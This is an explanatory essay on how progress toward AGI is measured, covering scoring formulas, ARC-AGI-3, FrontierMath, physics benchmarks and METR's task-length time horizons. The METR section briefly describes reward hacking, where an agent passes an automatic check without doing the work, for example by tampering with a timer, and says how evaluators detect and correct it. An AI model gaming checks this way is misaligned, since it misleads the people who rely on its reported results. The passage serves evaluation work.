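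Adaptation has changed most visibly. Hendrycks and colleagues relate it to ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unexplained rules, on which GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the human baseline at almost every level. Induction, which they relate to the earlier ARC-AGI puzzles, has probably improved too. Those puzzles also require finding a rule, in their case the one behind a visual pattern. The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the private tasks in the second version (ARC Prize, 2025). In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize with 91.25% on hidden tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The article doesn't specify which version was used. Because Chen's system is a contest entry, the result is better evidence about the puzzles than about general-purpose models.

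These gains hardly affect the total. If a 2026 model had full marks for reasoning and otherwise matched GPT-5, it would score 60%. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to ten open mathematical problems would add nothing, because GPT-5 already had ten out of ten for mathematics. The score measures how close a system is to an educated adult and doesn't increase for ability beyond that level. This is sensible for a definition of AGI, but it means that much of what impressed people in 2026 doesn't affect the score.

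Memory storage could add far more, but the evidence that it has changed is weaker. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues noted in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper from March 2026, that many current systems learn only during training or from the text they are given. A model with this limitation and full marks for everything else would score 90%.

### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

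Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited it, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead proposes changing how the total is calculated. He argues that human abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that the weakest component often limits a complex machine. He concludes that general intelligence should require adequate ability in every area, so that brilliance at mathematics can't make up for a missing memory.

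His formula uses the generalised mean:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ x_i^p)^(1/p)

Here x_i is the score for ability i as a fraction of full marks, and n is the number of abilities. The exponent p controls how far a strength can offset a weakness. When p is 1, M_p is the ordinary (arithmetic) average. As p approaches 0, M_p approaches the geometric mean, which for ten abilities is the tenth root of the product of their scores. When p is −1, M_p is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further. As p approaches negative infinity, M_p approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

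Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and zero on one. The arithmetic mean of its scores is (9 × 0.9 + 0) / 10 = 81%, but the geometric mean is zero, because any product that includes a zero is zero. How close the system appears to be to AGI therefore depends on which average is used.

No value of p is obviously right, so Fourati averages M_p over every p from −1 to 1. For GPT-5 he finds 58% when p is 1 (the total from his data is a point higher than the published 57%), 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0, and nearly 0% at −0.5 and below. M_p averages about 46% over the positive half of the range and about 1% over the negative half, so GPT-5's overall score is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

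GPT-5 scores zero for storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. It is 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth to keep the calculation from breaking down when p is negative. In the example with nine scores of 90%, this substitution raises the geometric mean from zero to 23%, and replacing the zero with a thousandth would raise it to 46%. The overall score is less sensitive to the substitution. Without it, GPT-5's 24% would fall only to about 22%.

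A bigger problem is that Fourati's score depends heavily on a single ability. He imagines a successor that matches GPT-5 in everything except storage, where it scores 30% instead of 0%. Its arithmetic mean rises by three points, but his averaged score more than doubles, from 24% to about 55%. Most of the gap between GPT-5's two scores therefore comes from its zero in storage. If used to track progress, his score could stay low for years and then jump after one improvement to memory.

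The result also depends on how finely the list divides the abilities. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean within reasoning, GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70% to 19%, because adaptation, which makes up a tenth of that ability, scored zero. He concludes that even 24% is optimistic, but it would be just as fair to conclude that dividing abilities more finely produces more zeros. He also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, between 10% and 18%. This is weak support for the lower figure, since a model's score on a set of puzzles depends on how hard the designers made them.

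A deaf historian would score zero for auditory processing, so her geometric mean would be zero however well she did elsewhere, yet nobody would say she lacked general intelligence. By contrast, someone who could retain nothing from one week to the next would struggle in almost any job. Fourati is right that some abilities are indispensable, but his formula treats all ten as indispensable, while the arithmetic mean treats none of them that way. Identifying the indispensable ones requires evidence about which weaknesses stop a system from doing things, and neither formula includes such evidence.

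### Equal weights and tests designed for people

Giving ten points to each ability looks arbitrary, and Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights would be reasonable. They chose equal weights to reward breadth and because they don't know which abilities matter most in an AI system. The choice has a fairly small effect on the score. Doubling the weight of any single ability would leave GPT-5 between 52% (for storage) and 61% (for mathematics or reading and writing). Only a drastic change would alter the score greatly, such as counting only the first four abilities in the table, which would give GPT-5 90%.

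A test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Psychologists can learn a lot from a short test because people who do well on pattern puzzles tend to do well at much else. That correlation was found in people and may not hold for language models. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this point about reasoning tests. They count Raven's matrices as evidence of abstract reasoning only, with no more weight than any other ability gets.

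Speed is the clearest mismatch, because a person's slow reaction reflects something about that person, but a model may reply slowly just because a data centre is busy. Burnell and colleagues exclude speed from their core abilities because it depends partly on hardware and networks, though they want testers to record it separately. If speed were excluded, GPT-5 would score 60%.

A model's training data may also have included the test questions or very similar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions and trying new ones. They also define each ability by a task and usually treat passing a particular benchmark as necessary but not sufficient, so that graders can switch to better tests as they appear. This should help the definition last but make scores from different years harder to compare.

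### DeepMind's profile without a total

Burnell and colleagues published their own list of ten abilities in March 2026. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (which include planning and resisting a tempting wrong move). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others.

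They object that earlier attempts, including Hendrycks's score in *A Definition of AGI*, neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare models with people robustly. The second criticism is stronger. Some of that paper's pass marks come from human results, such as 86% on a test of deduction, but others are round numbers, such as 80% for reading clocks.

DeepMind's alternative has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of private tasks, and an independent organisation checks the tasks and results. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each ability. *Levels of AGI*, by contrast, compared systems with skilled adults. The choice of comparison group matters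 because a system could outperform 60% of the general sample on tasks involving numbers and still be a poor accountant.

The ten scores aren't combined into a total, so a high score can't offset a low one. A system above the median on all ten abilities would do at least as well as half the sample on each. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile on all ten, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures everything people can do. They also say that a system that lags behind people on even one ability would clearly lack the generality of human intelligence. This is the strictest version of Fourati's principle, in which only the lowest score matters, and the example of the deaf historian is a problem for it too.

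The paper profiles hypothetical systems because good tests don't yet exist for several of the abilities. To encourage people to build them, Google DeepMind ran a competition with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) asked entrants to design tests for the five abilities with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

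Turn Bench, a set of simple games, was one of the winners for executive functions. In its farm games, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of Turn Bench's creators, describes a game in which Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. The model's output called this a "critical mistake" and then concluded "I must finish what I started". In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures beat which. All five human testers found these games trivial, while some models forgot a winning match-up or failed to notice when the rules had reversed.

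These tasks, easy for people and hard for models, are the kind DeepMind hoped for, but five testers are far from a representative sample. The creator also admits that there is no evidence yet that success at these games predicts success at real work, and finds it odd to attribute cognitive abilities to language models at all. The rest of the competition is harder to assess. nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports that online commenters complained that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated. Even if they were right, the test might still work well.

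DeepMind launched a narrower benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, on Kaggle on 24 November. Kelly (2026) announced the 544-prompt benchmark in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that it tests whether a model answers simple everyday questions correctly every time, not just once. Burnell and colleagues had warned that a model can produce very different results when it repeats the same task, and a percentile from a single attempt would conceal that variation.

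### Should notes and search count as memory?

An agent can save notes to a file, open them in a new session and answer a question about last week. Whether that counts as memory affects the score more than any plausible change to the score's weighting.

Hendrycks and colleagues would not count it if the notes depended on an external tool. They call such workarounds "capability contortions", which use a strength to conceal a weakness. Developers put whole code bases into a model's working memory because the model can't store what it learns, and they add a search engine because its recall is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is expensive and breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They would prefer a built-in module that keeps adjusting the model as it gains experience.

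Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use and because outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit that the same model would then count as more intelligent when someone improves its harness, like a person who is handed a calculator. They also admit that a history test with web access would measure searching instead of memory. At a minimum, they want the human participants to have the same tools.

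The harness can certainly contribute a lot to a score. ARC Prize (2026) reports that in mid-2026 the company Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 with a small open-source language model that plays the games by writing and running Python code. It would be strange to ignore that result or to credit it to the model alone.

Testers could run the storage tests with and without a notes file and publish both results. Notes would probably be enough for recalling a phone number. Remembering a preference for the Oxford comma is a better test, because the system has to apply the preference without a reminder, and a note doesn't help if nothing prompts the system to read it. If GPT-5 passed every storage test with a notes file, and graders allowed the file, its score would rise from 57% to 67%, and Fourati's version of the score would rise from 24% to about 62%.

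## Have models moved from conversation to sustained reasoning?

The strongest models can now solve hard problems at the level of a specialist if the problem is clearly stated and a computer can check the answer. That is enough for level 2 of OpenAI's scale, "Reasoners". The best evidence comes from physics problems with no published answers and from games without instructions. On the games, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% depending on how much of its earlier work it could keep, which again raises the question of what counts as memory.

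### How a language model learns to reason

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, so it can't work out much if it has to answer a hard question immediately. Writing out the steps helps, because each step becomes part of the input for the next. A model that has written "17 × 6 = 102" can use the 102 without calculating it again.

In 2022 researchers found that prompting a model to write out its steps improved its reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) traces the path from that technique to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Although o1 is long out of date, its successors still rely on special training and extra computation for each question.

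The training method is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. Suppose the model gets a mathematics problem with a known answer and writes eight solutions. A program checks the final answers and gives a reward of 1 for each right one and 0 for each wrong one. If two are right, the average reward is 0.25. A common version subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for the right solutions and −0.25 for the wrong ones. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the right solutions slightly more likely and the wrong ones slightly less likely. After a huge number of problems, the model more often does things that lead to right answers, such as checking a sum or dropping an approach that has stalled, even if nobody wrote those habits into the training.

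If all eight solutions fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, so developers need hard problems that the model can sometimes solve. The reward also depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a lucky assumption gets the same reward as a proof.

Because the method needs an automatic check, it works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if the underlying model already knows a lot about it and the answers can be checked exactly.

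The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of how much reasoning has helped. It is a single score that Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the top score among non-reasoning models. Some of that difference probably reflects where the laboratories put their money and best people.

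### Research mathematics with a known answer

Epoch AI built FrontierMath with professional mathematicians because older mathematics tests had become too easy. It added the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, the question writers were mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each spent a few weeks on a small piece of research and condensed the result into a question that a computer could mark. In the set-up described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens, the chunks in which it processes text. It gets a point only for the right final answer.

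The best score on Tier 4 at launch was about 5%. Across all attempts, models had solved three of the 50 problems, relying on correct assumptions that they hadn't properly justified. Epoch warned that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch now keeps private. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated.

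Corrections to the test explain a little of the rise. In June 2026, after OpenAI had found more errors than expected, Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If all 19 official answers had been wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original set. Scores from before June are therefore probably a bit too low, but the errors can't explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

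The solutions have improved too. Jay Pantone of Marquette University contributed several problems, two of which GPT-5.2 Pro solved. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that he judged the solutions valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Training that rewards only final answers would encourage such shortcuts. Pantone also wrote the last problem to be solved, and he found Astra's solution quite close to his own.

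OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen many of the problems and their solutions, which is a good reason to be suspicious of its scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier model than Astra, solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 it didn't have. The difference could be chance, but leaked answers would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI had. Astra missed only one private problem in total, so it missed at most one of those that OpenAI hadn't seen.

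Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, covers many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best score was 8%. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The comparison is uneven because Fable had tools, which can replace knowledge or reasoning on questions about obscure facts.

The exam also ranks the models differently from FrontierMath, so how well a model reasons still depends on the subject. In the table OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 by 97.6% to 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but loses by 57.2% to 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a similar split in the Epoch index, where Astra's 170 for mathematics was a record but its 164 for software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167.

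### Fifty unpublished calculations in physics

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 problems from specialists across theoretical physics. The problems came from current research and had definite but unpublished answers. They call these "turn-the-crank" problems because solving one means extending a known result with known techniques. They estimate that a leading expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and that specialists in neighbouring areas would need considerably longer.

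One problem concerns a kind of stretched-out black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper covers a similar case in five dimensions, and the solver has to find it, adapt its equations to four, and write a program that solves them and handles difficulties at the endpoints. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to do this.

Chandra and colleagues gave five agents the problems without hints and marked only the final numbers. The agents could search the web in one round and had only local tools for writing and running code in the other. With the web, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. Two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21. Astra's answers cost about $2.30 each.

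Without web access, Astra and Opus each solved 46 problems. A person couldn't understand the notation in some of these problems without looking up the background paper, so the models have apparently memorised much of the physics literature. In two of its four failures in this round, Astra wrongly rejected the problem as impossible.

DeepSeek's model produced about 25 times as much output as Astra in the round with web access but solved little more than half as many problems, so more text didn't mean better reasoning. Extra computation evidently helps much less when a model can't use it to find its own mistakes.

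Several more of Astra's answers seemed wrong at first, but they turned out to be right when the specialists looked again and found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. This checking would have missed any mistake that Astra and a specialist shared. But the answers are hard to guess, so two independent mistakes would rarely produce the same number.

Each agent attempted the problems only once. If the 50 problems were a random sample of such calculations, 49 successes would be consistent with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%. The comparison with people is also less precise than it appears, because the human times are the experts' estimates and nobody tested a group of physicists on all 50 problems. A physicist could probably attempt only a fraction of them.

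### Games without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can use a few keys, undo a move or click on a square, but isn't told what the controls do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowing other games is little help. The player has to try things, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules from earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so fast reactions don't matter.

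To compare models with people, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark only if at least two finished every level. When ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people can solve each game, though a typical person would fail some of them.

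A model's score depends on how many actions it takes, because a player who has understood the rules wastes few moves. For each level that the model completes, the score is:

S = (h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline. The formula limits the bonus for beating the baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

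The baseline is the median for only the people who completed the level, which makes it a fairly demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed, on average, about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra kept notes in its own compact algebraic shorthand, recording each game's objects and rules, the player's position and the order of the next few moves. Once a frontier model had worked out the rules, it generally played about as efficiently as people do, whereas ARC Prize had expected that even a model able to win would need far more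 exploration than a person.

People still learn the games far more cheaply. Astra's run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses. The standard one carries the model's visible reply over to the next move, so the model can leave itself notes, but discards its private reasoning. OpenAI's engineers had complained in July that losing this reasoning forces a model to work out the game again at every move, and that the harness also drops the oldest moves in long games. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning and condenses older parts of a long game.

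ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, extra thinking clearly improved scores from low effort upwards. Oddly, the model scored higher with reasoning effort set to none than with low effort. Perhaps a model that can't think privately does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which this harness preserves. With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly mattered. Even with effort set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to keep, the score rose from 35.2% with the standard harness to 96.7% with the adapter. The way the harness handles long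 games therefore probably explains a good part of the gap.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only half right. Astra couldn't reach 99.9% without the harness, but the same two settings raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only from 13.3% to 38.3%, and that was on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones Astra played.

In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese commentary on the AGI claims, 吴 (2026) suggests that 62.7% is closer to the model's own ability and 99.9% to that of a specially optimised system. But the standard harness also determines what information the model retains, so neither number measures the model alone.

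ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust custom harnesses. In earlier tests, a harness that Duke University researchers developed on a few of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. That harness contained human ideas about how to play certain games. OpenAI already uses the Provider Adapter's settings in its own products, and they worked across 55 games that OpenAI hadn't seen, so they are unlikely to have given the model a strategy for the games.

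The 99.9% figure is fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human players also remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier. The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other because every model plays under the same conditions. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with the notes it chooses to write, and Astra falls well short of that standard. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

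Astra's successors and rivals have since roughly matched the higher figure. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These scores probably come from the second kind of harness, since the same list has GPT-6 at 99.95%.

ARC Prize warned at the benchmark's launch that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and repeated the warning when Astra saturated it. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover a narrow range of skills, and their rules and goals are fixed. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, which is rarely true of work with customers or colleagues.

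### Have the models reached level 2?

Press descriptions of OpenAI's level 2 require a system to solve basic problems as well as a person who has a doctorate but no tools. Such a person, even one from a neighbouring field, would be unable to solve most of the physics problems, and Astra solved almost all of them. Astra could run code even without web access, which a strict reader could object to, but the descriptions rule out tools only for the person. The most capable models have reached level 2 by a wide margin, unless their results are less impressive than they look.

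High scores are poor evidence of reasoning if the models saw the answers in training. That is unlikely for the physics problems, because none of the answers were publicly available as far as Chandra and colleagues know. Some contributors used AI tools to prepare their solutions, though, so a few answers could have leaked that way. Humanity's Last Exam is weaker evidence, because most of its questions have been public since early 2025.

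Models might also solve a problem by matching it to a familiar solution without understanding either. Two of the weaker agents, built on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, did something like this with the black hole problem when they could search the web. They applied the published five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer. Astra adapted the formulas correctly, which takes more than copying, but the physics problems were still variations on published work.

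ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether models are just matching patterns, because nothing has been published about its hidden games and the model has to discover the rules by playing. It isn't conclusive, because a company could generate huge numbers of similar games and train a model on them. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, by accident or design. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it what the numbers meant. ARC Prize made the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones to make such training less useful.

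Neither kind of test addresses the complaint that models can reason only about well-defined problems. In ARC-AGI-3 the model has to find the goal, but a designer has already set one. Chandra and colleagues point out that in physics, a calculation with a definite answer comes late, after someone has chosen a question worth asking and turned it into something that can be calculated. When a problem proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is equally interesting. In the group's experience, current agents are bad at this, though the group admits that it can't quantify the weakness and that other physicists may have had better results.

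*PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of 106 theoretical physics problems, tries to test more of the process. In 43 of them, the model has to work out what happens to a published theory when its conditions change. *PHYRD* also argues that getting the right number doesn't prove that the argument behind it is valid, which is a fair criticism of any test that marks only final answers.

Well-posed problems can also be much harder than these. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. Astra resolved two, and the other four systems resolved none.

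## How is the length of task an AI can complete measured?

The fuller description of OpenAI's level 3 requires an agent that can work for several days, so testing for that level requires a way to measure task length. An ordinary benchmark score doesn't show task length, because a model can score 80% on five-minute tasks or on five-day tasks. The best-known measure that does is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model has a stated chance of success, usually 50% or 80%.

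By this measure, GPT-4 could handle tasks of about four minutes in 2023, and the strongest models of late 2026 can handle tasks of about a working week. The tasks come almost entirely from software and related fields. The evidence for rapid growth is much stronger than the evidence for any single model's figure, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Timing people and testing models

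METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a method that starts with a suite of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and comes with precise instructions and a program that marks the result. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest take more than 20 hours. Tasks between these extremes include writing a function and training a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories.

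METR counts work as one long task only if its parts depend on one another. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one and finish in an hour. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

METR measures the length of a task by paying skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the recorded time is two hours, slightly less than the ordinary average of two hours and 20 minutes. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation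 and validity of AI time horizons*, people typically make about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

The professionals whose times METR records are new to every task, which makes them slower. Suppose the task is to fix a bug that applies an online shop's discount twice. The programmer who maintains the shop might fix it in 20 minutes, but a freelancer who has never seen the code might need two hours. METR would record two hours, so it recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a contractor.

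Next, METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a suitable harness, and fixes any failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. The real test uses a separate, larger set. The agent gets six independent runs at each task, each with a token and time limit.

An agent can pass an automatic test without doing the work, and AI researchers call this reward hacking. If the task is to make a program run faster, for example, an agent might tamper with the timer. METR looks for reward hacking with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores where necessary. They also check that the agent had enough tokens to finish. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model, and METR skips some models.

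### From a list of passes and failures to a horizon

These runs give METR a long list of passes and failures, each with a human time attached. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

In this formula, t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e^(−β).

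METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the results. Some tasks belong to families of close variants, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight. Nine variants together count as much as three unrelated tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, METR redraws task families, tasks and runs at random from its data many times, refits the curve each time, and reports how widely the estimates vary.

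Consider a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, the figures that Huxiu gave for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, so going from one horizon to the other takes log₂(720/70), or about 3.36 doublings. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1. That gives:

β = ln(4) / 3.36 ≈ 0.41

Each doubling of the task's length therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 0.66. The model succeeds on half of all 12-hour tasks, 40% of 24-hour tasks and about 33% of 40-hour tasks. Because this decline is gradual, the curve's success rates look high for long tasks but make the model look unreliable on short ones. The 99% horizon, where the odds are 99 to 1, is ln(99)/0.41 ≈ 11 halvings below 12 hours, or about 20 seconds.

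It would be very surprising if a model that often completes a full day's programming could reliably do only 20 seconds of work at a time. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. For example, if one task in a hundred has a faulty marking program, even a perfect agent scores only 99%.

### A constant chance of failure

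The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in 2025. On his model, an agent has the same chance of going wrong in each minute of the work, measured in human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each second. It is the continuous version of a fixed error rate for each step. The formula needs only the 50% horizon, which now works like a half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

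The 80% horizon is then always 32% of the 50% horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that is about 3.9 hours, more than three times the 70 minutes in the example. The curves differ even more for very short and very long tasks.

| Human time | METR's logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 minutes | 93% | 99% |
| 70 minutes | 80% | 93% |
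| 3.9 hours | 66% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 10% |
| 100 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

If the logistic curve is right, a company could give a 100-hour task to several copies of the model and have a fair chance that one succeeds, but it would need hundreds of copies if the constant-rate curve is right. Tests on much longer tasks could show which curve is right, but METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours until November 2026.

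Repeated runs provide some evidence against a single failure rate. If failures were random, an agent that repeated a task near its horizon would usually get a mixture of passes and failures. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon at the time. GPT-5 passed about a third of these tasks every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If runs are treated as independent, the logistic curve predicts that about 60% of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. An agent's success therefore depends heavily on the particular task, as well as on the task's length.

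A revised version of Ord's model could allow for this by giving each task its own failure rate. Tasks with high failure rates would cause many failures early on, while the agent would keep succeeding for a long time on tasks with low rates. The combined curve would be shallower than one based on a single half-life, as METR's curve is.

METR's curve is probably too shallow, though. In a note on its statistical choices, METR (2026) explains that the fit is very sensitive to performance on very easy tasks. A few failures there flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both of the largest corrections applied to the example, its horizons would be 7.8 hours and 2 hours 20 minutes, a ratio of 3.3, compared with the 3.1 predicted by Ord's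 model. The chance of success on a 40-hour task would drop from 33% to 13%, while the 99% horizon would rise from 20 seconds to almost nine minutes. The corrections may be smaller and needn't occur together, but they show how much of the apparent unreliability could come from the curve.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted a logistic curve and an exponential decay to models' results on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves produced almost identical model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary of success rates, not as an explanation of how a model's reasoning fails.

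### From minutes to a working week

When METR first published its results in March 2025, the longest horizon among frontier models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripling each year. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date, but neither fitted nearly as well as steady doubling. The method doesn't assume exponential growth, because METR estimates each model's horizon from that model's own results before plotting it against the release date.

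METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved the tests to Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute. Changing the software made little difference overall, but changing the tasks made the recent trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

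The table below gives METR's January estimates for the first five models and a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March, so the January figures are slightly out of date.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
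| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

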